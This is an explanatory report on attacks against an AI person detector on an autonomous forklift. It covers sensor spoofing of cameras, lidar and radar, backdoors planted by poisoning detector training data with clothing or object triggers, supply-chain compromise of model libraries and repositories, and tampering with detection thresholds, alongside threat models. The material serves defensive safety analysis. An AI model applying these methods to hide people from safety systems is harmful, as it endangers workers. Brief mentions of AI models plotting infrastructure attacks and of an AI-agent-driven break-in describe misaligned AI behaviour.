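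An attacker can use electromagnetic interference to corrupt the electrical signals inside a camera as they pass from the pixels to the circuit that turns them into numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used this method to produce rainbow-like bands of false colour, and the object detectors they tested made significant errors. Depending on the image, such errors could hide a person or create a phantom. Conventional digital integrity checks don't detect this attack because they only verify that nobody has changed the numbers since the sensor produced them, and these numbers are already wrong when they leave the sensor.

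Many image sensors have some pixels that receive no light, which the camera uses to calibrate black. These pixels can also reveal the interference. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports that monitoring them for unusual variation detects attacks with high accuracy on several sensor models. If the forklift stopped whenever this check detected interference, the attack would cause a needless stop instead of a missed person.

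### Erasing a person from lidar data

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If t is the time between a pulse and its echo and c is the speed of light, the distance is

d = ct/2

An echo from a person 6 metres away arrives after 40 billionths of a second. The receiver can't normally distinguish that echo from other suitable light arriving at about the same time, so a false pulse after 20 billionths of a second would make an object appear 3 metres away. Time-of-flight cameras work similarly, though some emit continuous light of varying brightness and measure how far the returning wave lags behind. The experiments below used lidars, so their success rates don't apply directly to those cameras.

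Early attackers found it difficult to make perception software detect an object that wasn't there. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes replaying false echoes in several patterns, none of which made the driving software Baidu Apollo detect an obstacle. A real car returned many more points over a much wider angle, so the learned detector didn't classify the false echoes as one. Later attacks used better-designed patterns and many more points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers a phantom car 5 to 8 metres ahead, which can make a fast vehicle brake hard. On the forklift, a phantom obstacle would cause a needless stop, which could shift the load if it were sudden.

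Removing a real person from the sensor's data is much more serious. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues did this to a spinning automotive lidar in *You Can't See Me* (2022) by exploiting two ordinary features. By default, the lidar keeps only the strongest echo for each beam. The lidar or the software behind it also discards echoes that appear to come from very close to the housing, where readings are unreliable. The attacker sends a strong false echo that appears to come from this near zone. The lidar keeps it instead of the real echo, and the filter then deletes it. The perception model receives no points from the person, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the model recognises people.

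In an outdoor test, a person crossed in front of a stationary vehicle at a distance of 4 metres, and all of their points disappeared while they were in the attacked area. Cao and colleagues also tested a car moving at about 5 km/h, using a traffic cone as the obstacle for safety. The success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them. The failures came from imprecise aiming.

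If 83.6% is the share of frames in which every point was removed, and frames are independent, the chance of removing every point in nine consecutive frames is about 20%. The chance of hiding a person from a learned detector could be considerably higher, because the detectors often missed pedestrians even when some of their points remained.

The danger also depends on when the person reappears. In a driving simulator, Cao and colleagues found that a car could still hit an obstacle that the attack had hidden for only 40% of the journey. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 metres per second and an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the forklift needs 1 metre, plus the distance it covers before the brake acts. At the simulated car's top speed of 32 km/h and the same deceleration, the distance is almost 20 metres. An attacker would therefore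 have to keep a person hidden until the forklift was very close.

### Newer lidars, mirrors and false positions

More recent work has moved partway towards realistic conditions. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, studied attacks at high speed and long distance because earlier demonstrations had taken place in controlled environments. However, they ran their removal test on a complete automated vehicle at only 5 km/h, at night on a private road, with a person driving. Bell, of the University of California, Irvine, reports that Sato and others tested nine commercial lidars and found safety deficiencies in both first-generation and later models.

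Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), these features make it hard to inject a phantom of a chosen shape, but an attacker can still remove objects without synchronising with the lidar. One way is to flood the receiver with pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that this reduces the point cloud to near-random noise, and that earlier countermeasures did not reliably prevent missed pedestrians. A learned detector that looks for the shape of a person finds none in the noise, so it can miss someone who is there. A simpler device that stops for anything in its zone would probably stop, because some of the random points would fall inside the zone.

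An attacker can falsify a lidar's measurements with a mirror, without using a laser, as *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes for automated vehicles. The mirror redirects the beam, but the lidar calculates the distance as if the beam had gone straight. It can therefore report a phantom object behind the mirror and receive little or no echo from the mirror itself. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes such phantoms for a vehicle-mounted lidar. This reduces needless stops but doesn't recover the missing echoes.

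Many mobile robots also use lidar to work out where they are. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this use of lidar in a robot travelling a long distance, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to indoor spaces. A wrong position would be dangerous if a vehicle used its position to decide how fast it may drive or which area its protective sensor should monitor, but it wouldn't hide anyone from a separate person detector.

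### Radar

Automotive radar usually sends out a signal whose frequency rises steadily in repeated sweeps. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter is at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The change in the echo from one sweep to the next gives the speed. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built an attacking radar that falsified both values together, so that the phantom vehicle moved as a real one would. In one demonstration, the vehicle ahead appeared to brake in an emergency, and in the other it appeared to accelerate. The false braking could cause a needless stop, while the false acceleration could be dangerous because the following vehicle might speed up towards a real obstacle.

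Radar attacks can also hide real objects. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes using noise to do this to automotive-grade radars. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a system that estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time, then adds false objects, hides real ones or shifts their apparent position. A radar fitted beside the forklift's camera would work in the dark, but an attacker could make it miss a person too.

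### When two sensors fail together

How much protection sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) gives depends on the rule for combining the data. Suppose an attack makes the lidar miss a person with probability 0.9, and the camera independently misses the same person with probability 0.1. If either detection is enough to stop the machine, it fails to stop with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both sensors must detect the person, that probability is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91, slightly worse than with the lidar alone. Requiring both detections reduces needless stops for phantom objects but lets an attacker hide a person by defeating a single sensor.

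Cao and colleagues tested three research systems that combine camera and lidar. They selected 100 pedestrians whom a lidar detector had recognised with high confidence in recorded road scenes, then digitally removed lidar points and left the camera images unchanged. Without the attack, the systems detected 73%, 80% and 63% of the pedestrians. At half the attack width needed to erase a pedestrian completely, all three detected only 4%. One of the systems, part of the driving software Autoware, accepts an obstacle only if the camera's and the lidar's detections overlap by at least half, so an intact camera image can't compensate for a missing lidar detection. These results are synthetic, but they show why a second sensor doesn't necessarily protect against an attack on the first. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, likewise describes how lidar removal can lead to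 a collision, provided that lidar dominates the fusion.

The multiplication in the example is also invalid when both sensors share a weakness. A stereo camera calculates depth from the difference between two images. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that shines light into both lenses to create false depth, and reports tests on a drone and a separate stereo camera. Having two lenses gives no protection against this attack, because the false depth comes from comparing their images. Two lidars of the same model could also share a weakness and fail together.

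Sensors of different types can also share a weakness. The survey of radio-frequency attacks mentions objects made of metal foil and stickers that hide a target and disrupt the fusion of data from several sensors. A conventional laser scanner beside the forklift's camera would share fewer weaknesses with it than a second camera would, provided the scanner could stop the truck on its own.

### Do these results apply to certified safety scanners?

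None of these experiments used a certified safety laser scanner or safety camera, and published spoofing tests on such devices are hard to find. Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* lists products for automated vehicles that meet SIL 2 and PL d. These scanners also depend on reflected light, and they react to any object, so a few phantom points could cause a needless stop more easily than with a learned detector. Erased echoes could still be dangerous.

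IEC 61496-3, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the standard for protective scanners of this kind. Its fourth edition, *Safety of machinery* (2025), includes tests for light interference, reflections from nearby surfaces and interference between two devices of identical design. It also lists single electrical faults for testing how the device behaves when a component fails. The related standard for light curtains, IEC 61496-2 (2020), uses incandescent lamps, fluorescent lamps and flashing beacons as sources of interference.

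These tests cover accidents well. The test with a second identical scanner comes closest to spoofing because it uses the right kind of light, but that scanner doesn't time its pulses to erase a person. Self-tests can reveal a dead laser or a broken receiver, but the laser and receiver may both work normally during a spoofing attack. The attacker may also be able to interfere with the self-test. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that electromagnetic interference can affect a lidar's monitoring sensors as well as its receiver, even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility.

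Reference boundary monitoring, an optional function in IEC 61496-3, could help against removal attacks. The scanner checks its distance to a fixed surface such as a wall or floor. If an attacker erases every echo in one direction, the scanner stops detecting the wall as well as the person, and losing the wall should stop the machine. This function suits a robot cell or a press much better than a forklift, whose surroundings change as it drives.

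The forklift's person detector falls outside IEC 61496-3, which doesn't address complex classification of objects. IEC TS 62998-1, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), is more general and covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, as well as combinations of sensors. Part 3 of the series, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), adds guidance on algorithms, including those based on training data. It requires manufacturers to consider, where applicable, misleading reflections and interference between sensors of the same design.

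A draft successor to Part 1, which the Slovenian standards body lists as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), adds requirements for controlling hazards that arise from security vulnerabilities. It refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and its content may still change. The draft also limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection, based on how often the safety function has to act. Such limits make sense for dust or sunlight, which don't depend on whether somebody is in the way, but an attacker can time the interference for when somebody is.

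Some attacks could be easier in a warehouse than on a road. Cao and colleagues removed more points at night than in daylight, and more at short distances than at long ones. A warehouse has little sunlight, short distances and slow vehicles, which are easier to aim at. But a certified scanner might treat a missing echo, or one that seems to come from its own housing, as a reason to stop, in which case the removal attack would halt the forklift. Only a test on that particular scanner can show how it would respond.

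## How can the model be corrupted through its data, suppliers or network?

An attacker can mislead a working model with a printed pattern or a false echo, but can also change the forklift's model itself, or the software and settings around it, sometimes long before the truck enters a warehouse. *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (Doran, 2022) divides the making of a neural network into three environments. Developers collect and label examples in the data set environment, train the network in the modelling environment, and run it on the machine's own hardware in the target environment. The paper is an informal discussion and predates much of the research on attacking detectors in this way, but its division is useful because different people have access to each environment.

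### Who can reach the model, and when

Few manufacturers would train the forklift's detector from scratch. Most would probably download pretrained weights, which are parameters someone else has trained on a large general collection of pictures. They would then fine-tune these weights, which means continuing the training on their own warehouse pictures.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
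|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | Add misleading pictures | A way to contribute data, or a website from which the developer copies images |
| Labelling | Remove or change labels | A job or an account at the labelling company |
| Pretrained weights | Hide unwanted behaviour in weights that others build on | An account on a public model repository, or control of a trusted publisher's account |
| Fine-tuning | Alter the training software as well as the data | The developer's computers, or those of a training contractor |
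| Deployment | Replace the weights file, threshold or monitored zone | The truck's computer, a service laptop or the site network |
| Updates | Send altered weights or software to many trucks | The manufacturer's release system |
| Retraining on site | Mislabel new pictures | Permission to mark stops as needless |

Doran expected industrial developers to make little use of public data sets, and a manufacturer that photographs its own warehouses gives outsiders few chances to add pictures. Labelling is harder to keep in-house because somebody has to draw a rectangle around every person in thousands of pictures, and developers often pay another company to do it.

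A manufacturer also can't check a supplied model for tampering by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because the weights can differ even without tampering. Training software usually shuffles the pictures at random, and when Doran trained a network on two similar platforms with the same data, the two versions made different mistakes.

### How a backdoor forms

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. An attacker who removed the labels from a third of the people in the training data would probably produce a poor detector, and the developer would notice when testing it. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so it is much harder to notice.

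Suppose an attacker wants the forklift's detector to miss anyone in a particular blue jacket. The poisoned pictures show people in that jacket without labels, while everybody else has a correct label. Detectors learn to treat whatever lies outside the labelled rectangles as background, so this one learns that a person in the blue jacket is background. The developer trains it in the usual way, which amounts to solving this problem:

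minimise Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, x′, y′) over θ

The first sum covers the clean pictures x with their correct labels y. The second covers the poisoned pictures x′, which contain the trigger, with the attacker's labels y′. The training procedure does not distinguish between the two sums.

The four-pixel classifier used earlier to explain adversarial examples shows why the clean pictures don't prevent this. It gave a picture of a person the score s = 0.4 and so a confidence p of about 0.60. Give it a fifth input z, which is 1 when the jacket is visible and 0 otherwise, and a weight v for that input, initially 0. The new score is s + vz, and the gradient of the loss with respect to v is

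(p − y)z

where y is 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person". In clean pictures z is 0, so the gradient is 0 and they have no influence on v. In a poisoned picture of this person, y is 0 and z is 1, so the gradient is 0.60 and training lowers v. After many such steps, v might be −10. Without the jacket, the score is still 0.4 and the classifier reports a person. With the jacket it is −9.6, a confidence of about 0.00007.

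The poisoned pictures also push the other four weights slightly in the wrong direction, but the far more numerous clean pictures push them back. A real network has no separate input for a blue jacket and has to learn to recognise one from pixels, but few clean pictures contradict what it learns about the jacket. If the training data also contained many correctly labelled pictures of people in the same jacket, these would counteract the poisoned ones.

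An ordinary test set is no better at revealing the backdoor. In the test by Kurzidem and colleagues, a backdoor that hid five more people would have raised the miss rate only from 25.19% to 25.25%. If nobody in the test pictures had worn the jacket, the rate would not have changed.

### Experiments with a T-shirt, an umbrella and a mug

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. The researchers filmed volunteers and labelled everyone except the person in the blue shirt. The resulting 502 pictures made up about 3% of the training set, and they added 50 more with poor light and long distances. They also labelled people who wore the same shirt in other colours, so the detectors learned to respond only to blue cloth and the bear together.

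Ma and colleagues tested the detectors on 17 videos from everyday places, including a meeting room, a car park entrance and a crowded basketball court. When the wearers walked away from the camera and the bear was out of view, the detectors found them. The 50 extra pictures raised the attack's average success rate against YOLOv3 from 85.88% to 97.88%. The attack counts as successful in a frame if no reported rectangle overlaps the wearer enough, so a badly placed rectangle counts as a success even though it might still stop a forklift.

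In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that needs even less access. The trigger is the position of two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They searched a public collection of 118,287 pictures, found this arrangement in 1,779 of them (1.5%) and removed the person's label. They changed only the labels and had no control over the training, so a dishonest labelling company could do the same.

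Because the trigger is a spatial relationship, it also worked with a different person and a different umbrella. When people moved the umbrella around while keeping it in the trigger position, the average success rates were 95.38% against YOLOv3 and 95.94% against YOLOv8. When the umbrella was outside that position, the person disappeared in only 0.47% and 1.62% of frames, respectively. A test set could therefore contain many umbrellas and show almost no sign of the attack if none of them were in the trigger position.

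Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in either study. The accuracy figures below are average precision across all object classes, and the success rates come from filmed scenes:

| Study and detector | Share of data poisoned | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 3–4% | 86.19% | 86.14% | 97.88% |
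| Ma and colleagues, CenterNet | 3–4% | 76.50% | 76.53% | 98.95% |
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 1.5% | 68.86% | 68.62% | 99.66% |
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLOv8 | 1.5% | 67.74% | 67.83% | 98.80% |

These success rates are higher than those of most printed patterns, and they hold at distances where patterns weaken. In the umbrella video with the longest range, 1 to 17 metres, the detector missed the person in more than 96% of frames. A backdoored detector has been trained to respond to its trigger, so the attack doesn't depend on an existing weakness as a printed pattern does. At a success rate of 98.80% per frame, the chance of staying hidden for nine consecutive frames is about 90% if misses are independent.

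None of these videos showed people working in a factory or warehouse, where umbrellas are rare. A worker carrying a box on one shoulder combines two objects in a similar way, though neither study tested this. Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed people carrying boxes even without an attack, so investigators could mistake a backdoor of this kind for an accidental gap in the training data.

A trigger also has to work wherever it appears in the picture. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, show that this is difficult with transformers, a newer type of detector. A backdoor trained with the trigger in one corner succeeded in up to 87% of cases when the trigger reappeared there at the same size. In a related test, the average success rate over positions across the whole picture was only about 4%. To address this, they trained with pictures of an ordinary mug taken from several angles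 and inserted at several sizes and positions. They report that the resulting attack is 36.62% more effective than earlier ones. This improvement matters for a moving machine such as a forklift, because its camera would see any trigger grow and shift as the truck approached.

### Is poisoned data enough?

Increasing the share of poisoned data helps an attacker most when that share is small. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), the attack's success rate was 57.53% with 1% of the data poisoned, 78.25% with 2% and 84.99% with 5%. Poisoning half the data raised it only to 89.97%.

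*TransCAB* (2022) reports success rates above 90% with only 0.14% of the data poisoned, which would be 28 pictures in a set of 20,000. The labels are correct, so a person who inspects the full-size pictures finds nothing wrong. The attack exploits the software that shrinks each picture to the size the detector requires. Simple shrinking methods ignore most of the original pixels. For example, a reduction to a tenth of the width and height may use only 4 of every 100. An attacker who alters those pixels can make a different picture appear after shrinking, one that contains an unlabelled person with the trigger. Inspectors would have to look at the shrunken pictures to see that person.

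Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) provide the main counter-evidence in *BadDet+*. They argue that earlier studies often overstated the success of attacks, because average precision can drop when a detector draws duplicate or misplaced rectangles, even if it still detects the object. They instead counted how many objects disappeared. Simple poisoning, which removes the labels of objects carrying a small coloured square, hid 35% of objects from the detector FCOS, 40% from Faster R-CNN and 97% from DINO. With photographs of real traffic signs, the figures fell to 15%, 0.5% and 70%. Poisoning more of the data made the attack little more effective unless it also reduced accuracy on clean images.

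They found a similar problem when the attacker changes a label instead of removing it. An earlier attack of this kind made the detectors report the false class more than 99% of the time, but the detectors also still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of the objects. If the forklift's detector reported both "pallet truck" and "person" for the same worker, the forklift would stop.

Dunnett and colleagues were much more successful when they assumed that the attacker also controls the training. They added a term to the loss that penalises the detector for recognising an object with the trigger. This attack hid 97% to 98% of objects in the general pictures and 60% to 85% of the real traffic signs. It could sometimes be noticed, because DINO's clean accuracy on the general pictures fell from 50.4 to 44.4, which a careful developer would want to explain. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference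 with Faster R-CNN. Poisoned data alone hid the T-shirt's wearer in 14.26% of frames on average, compared with 94.00% when they also manipulated the training.

The high success rates for people don't contradict the low ones for traffic signs, because Dunnett and colleagues tried to make any type of object disappear with a small square, while the T-shirt and umbrella attacks hid only people and used large triggers. The type of detector also matters a lot. If the forklift uses a YOLO detector, a dishonest labelling company might be able to plant a working backdoor, but with Faster R-CNN the company would probably need help from somebody who controls the training.

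### Downloaded weights, compromised software and updates

Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor in downloaded weights but doesn't reliably remove it. Ma and colleagues retrained a backdoored CenterNet model with two additional classes, as an unsuspecting customer might, and the attack's average success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and in most cases the object-hiding attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

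Attackers have already compromised software that many developers use to build detectors. In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of the Ultralytics library, which provides several of the YOLO detectors. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the main download site for Python software, the attacker first took over the project's automated publishing process and then used a stolen upload token. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version was available for about twelve hours and the second for one.

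The malicious code ran when a program loaded a YOLO model, and it used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) notes that this code was in the downloadable packages but not in the project's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it. Code that runs whenever software loads a detector could also alter the detector's weights or threshold.

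Model repositories face the same kind of attack. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) reported that an imitation of an OpenAI model had reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. The imitation delivered a program that steals passwords and other data. Its page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. In July, Hugging Face itself was broken into, and *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attack as powered by an AI agent. An attacker with enough access could replace files that thousands of developers trust, though a break-in alone doesn't show that anyone altered the hosted models.

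Just opening a downloaded model can be dangerous. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* describes flaws in three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple that let code hidden in a model's accompanying data run when the model was loaded. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the flaws, and the companies fixed them by the end of July 2025. There was no sign of abuse as of December 2025, despite the word "hacked" in the headline.

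Malicious models seem to be rare. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious language models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. However, a search for hidden programs can't rule out backdoors of the T-shirt kind, which consist of ordinary-looking numbers in the weights. None of these incidents involved a person detector, so they are evidence that attackers can reach the suppliers, but not that anyone has used this route to make a machine miss people.

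Updates extend the risk beyond the first delivery. If an attacker gets into the manufacturer's release system, one altered file can reach every truck in the fleet, including trucks that passed a thorough assessment with the previous version.

Retraining on site gives an attacker another way to corrupt the model. Suppose the warehouse staff mark needless stops on a screen and the manufacturer then uses the frames from those stops as training examples without people. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning could create the same missing labels as in the T-shirt experiment by marking real stops for workers in a certain jacket as needless. Some systems instead use federated learning, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and sends only the parameter changes to a central server. Ma and colleagues point out that a malicious participant can manipulate these changes to plant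 a backdoor in the shared model.

### Attacks that need no machine-learning skill

An attacker who can already write to the truck's computer or network has simpler options, such as replacing the video stream. If they can insert data between the camera and the detector, they can send a recording of an empty aisle, and the detector will correctly report no people in it. Cutting the connection would be much less dangerous, because the truck should treat missing images as a fault and stop.

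Replaying recorded footage is harder on a moving truck than on a fixed machine. The recording has to match the truck's speed and turns, or software that compares the images with the wheel sensors could detect the mismatch. A ceiling camera above a robot cell has almost the same background all day, so a recording from a quiet hour could look plausible. If that camera sends its images over the building's network, an attacker also has more places to interfere with them than on a short cable inside a truck.

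Changing the confidence threshold takes even less effort. If the attacker raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, the detector discards the person who scored 0.62. Every morning, a colleague steps in front of the truck to check that it stops. That colleague may score 0.95, in which case the truck will still pass the check. Workers who are bending down or half-hidden tend to score lower, so they lose their protection first.

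The monitored zone is another ordinary setting. Suppose the truck reacts to people up to 3 metres ahead. With the speed and deceleration assumed earlier (2 metres per second and 2 metres per second squared), it needs 1 metre for braking, plus 0.4 metres if the brake takes 0.2 seconds to act, so the zone leaves a comfortable margin. If an attacker shortens the zone to 1 metre, the truck has only 0.6 metres left for braking and reaches a person standing still at

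√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.3 metres per second

The detector still works perfectly in this case, and its recall on a test set is unchanged.

An attacker can change the detector without altering its code by replacing the weights file. Doran describes a common tool that stores the network's structure in one file and its weights in another. The attacker doesn't need to train a replacement, because an older release or a public model with the same structure may load and run normally. The replacement might detect most people in plain view but miss many who are partly hidden by racks. The truck would accept the file unless it verified a digital signature or performed a similar check.

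These changes require far less specialised knowledge than an adversarial patch, which must work after printing and from changing angles and distances, and which other people can see. A changed threshold or zone avoids both problems. It also works in any light, endangers everyone in front of the truck, and stays in place after the attacker has left.

The hard part is getting access, which an adversarial patch doesn't require. A shared service password or an open network port could make the intrusion easy, while a separate network and a locked cabinet could make it harder than printing a patch. Attackers have overcome such obstacles, as in the 2017 TRITON attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers.

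Even read-only access to the truck's files would help an attacker. With a copy of the model's weights, they could use a white-box attack to optimise an adversarial patch for this detector. A later check of the files would show no changes.

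## Who would attack such a system, and how likely is it?

Printed patterns, false echoes and changed settings can all defeat the forklift's detector, but only if someone wants to attack it and can reach the truck, in person or through a network. A threat model describes who that attacker is and what they want, know and can reach. Manufacturers will also need one to comply with the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

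### Harming someone and halting production

Halting production is the easier aim. A well-designed truck stops when its camera goes dark, its data connection drops or a self-test fails, so almost any crude interference causes a needless stop. That can block an aisle or, if the whole fleet stops, close the warehouse.

An attacker can injure somebody only if the detector misses a person in the truck's path, that person doesn't step aside, and no other device prevents the collision. Suppose an attacker changes a setting so that the truck fails to react to one person in ten, and one in a hundred of those people doesn't move away in time. If ten people an hour cross the truck's path, there will be a collision about every 100 hours. The attacker doesn't need to time anything but can't choose the victim. Interference that lasts only a minute is much less likely to hurt anyone, unless the attacker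 times it for when someone is in the way. Without such timing, even if it hid everybody from the detector, the chance of a collision would be about 1 in 600 on otherwise the same assumptions.

Another drawback of adversarial clothing for an attacker is that it hides only its wearer. Someone who wanted to hurt a colleague would have to get the colleague to wear it. A person hoping to claim compensation for a staged accident might accept the risk of injury, but this seems unlikely.

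The two aims can also combine. If an attacker causes needless stops day after day, the warehouse staff may turn down the detector's sensitivity themselves, and the truck will then miss real people.

### Criminals, states and competitors

Extortion groups want money, and shutting down a warehouse gives them leverage. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, argues that organised criminals usually have little interest in physical harm because hurting people is bad for business. They also have little reason to attack the detector, because they can stop every truck at once by encrypting the computers that assign pallets to trucks.

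State-backed groups have more patience and may want physical effects. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, timed an attack on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022 to coincide with a missile strike. It had spent months learning the substations' control logic, which it then used to trip circuit breakers. According to TechTarget, fear of retaliation probably restrains states, though less so in a war. Few warehouses would justify months of preparation, but one that supplies an army might.

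Activists and people with a personal grievance are harder to predict. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann told TechTarget she worried that anyone determined enough can now use AI to learn about industrial control from public manuals and drawings. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions a recent French case in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires.

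A competitor could gain from making a rival's truck look unreliable, and a few needless stops during a customer trial would be enough. Causing an injury would be a far more serious crime and might put customers off all camera-based trucks, including the competitor's own.

### What happened in the TRITON attack

The best-known attack on industrial safety equipment took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had safety controllers, which are computers that work separately from the ordinary control system and shut the process down when, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. According to the security company FireEye, the attackers spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they reached the workstation engineers used to program these controllers. From there they used malware, now known as TRITON, to try to reprogram the controllers.

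The attempt failed safely. Each controller has redundant processors that check whether they hold the same program, and when this check failed, the controllers shut the process down. After a shutdown in August 2017, the owner called in investigators, who found the malware. The US Department of Justice counts two emergency shutdowns in total.

In 2022, the department published an indictment of an employee of a research institute belonging to Russia's defence ministry. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run in an unsafe state while appearing to work normally, and that the accused and others later tried and failed to get into the computers of a US company that owned similar plants. No court has tested these allegations.

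The case is strong evidence that some attackers are willing to disable equipment that protects lives. FireEye pointed out that these attackers already had access to the ordinary control system, so they could have halted production without touching the safety controllers. The case is weaker evidence that they had decided to hurt anyone, because FireEye thought they had probably caused the shutdown by accident while still developing the ability to do physical damage.

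TRITON provides no evidence about how vulnerable machine learning is, because the controllers ran conventional programs that did not recognise people. If anything, it supports the view that a capable attacker targets the software and the network. The forklift could also lack the check that exposed the TRITON attack. If an attacker changes the confidence threshold everywhere the forklift stores it, the copies still agree and the forklift keeps driving.

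### Suppliers, visitors and workers

A supplier of training data, weights or updates has the deepest access to the detector but would lose its business if caught tampering. A bribed or angry employee is a more plausible attacker than the company itself, and so is an outsider who breaks into the supplier, as happened with the Ultralytics library in 2024.

Visitors include lorry drivers, maintenance contractors and customers on a tour. They can reach the aisles but usually not the truck's settings, and they seldom get a second try. A visitor who wants to cause trouble can tape over the lens in a few seconds, whereas a pattern that hides people from detection takes preparation and may not work on this camera. An employee with a grudge has much better access and knows where people walk and when nobody is watching.

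Most people who interfere with protective devices probably don't want to hurt anyone. A 2006 study by HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. It attributed about a quarter of all machine accidents to such manipulation. Both figures are based on a survey rather than an inspection of randomly chosen machines, and they are now twenty years old. Even if the true share of bypassed devices were a quarter as high, bypassing would still be common.

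When workers bypass a safety device, they usually do it to finish sooner or see the workpiece better. The 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the standard for devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard, therefore includes a method for judging how strong the incentive to bypass a device is.

The forklift could create the same incentive. If it stops for a shadow every five minutes and each stop takes 15 seconds, it loses 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A shift leader who knows the service password could raise the threshold, and a worker could tilt the camera or mark genuine stops as needless. Neither would think of this as an attack, but it would put a person in the aisle in as much danger as if a hacker had done it.

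The table applies these considerations to the forklift. Its last column is a judgement based on motive and access, because nobody has measured these frequencies.

| Attacker | Main aim | Access | Skill needed | Most likely method | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group | Halt production for money | Remote, through the office network or a service connection | Moderate | Lock the computers that direct the trucks | High for a stoppage, low for an injury |
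| State-backed group | Disrupt supplies, perhaps cause damage | Remote, or through a supplier | High | Altered update or settings | Low for most warehouses |
| Activist or lone hacker | Attention or revenge | Remote | Moderate, and falling | Whatever is badly protected | Low to moderate |
| Competitor | Make the product look unreliable | Little without inside help | Low | Needless stops during a trial | Low |
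| Supplier's employee | Money or revenge | Training data, weights or updates | Moderate to high | Backdoor or altered labels | Low, but hard to discover |
| Visitor | Prank, protest or staged accident | The aisle, briefly | Low to block a camera, high to hide a person | Covered lens | Moderate for a stop, low for an injury |
| Employee with a grudge | Revenge | The truck, every day | Low | Changed settings or ordinary sabotage | Low, but dangerous |
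| Worker who wants fewer stops | Get the job done | The truck, every day | Very low | Raised threshold, tilted camera, false "needless stop" marks | High |

### Why sceptics doubt that anyone would bother

Some researchers doubt that adversarial examples matter much in practice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised the then-common assumption that an attacker may only make changes to an image that are too small for people to notice. They found few realistic situations in which an attacker would be limited this way. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

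They also pointed out that an attacker who can choose the input can exploit the model's ordinary mistakes without calculating anything. This applies to the forklift, where Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed people carrying boxes. An attacker who knows this could carry a box to avoid detection.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined phishing pages (imitations of company websites used to steal passwords) that had got past a commercial machine-learning detector. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or altering the company's logo, and there was no sign of the gradient calculations common in the research literature.

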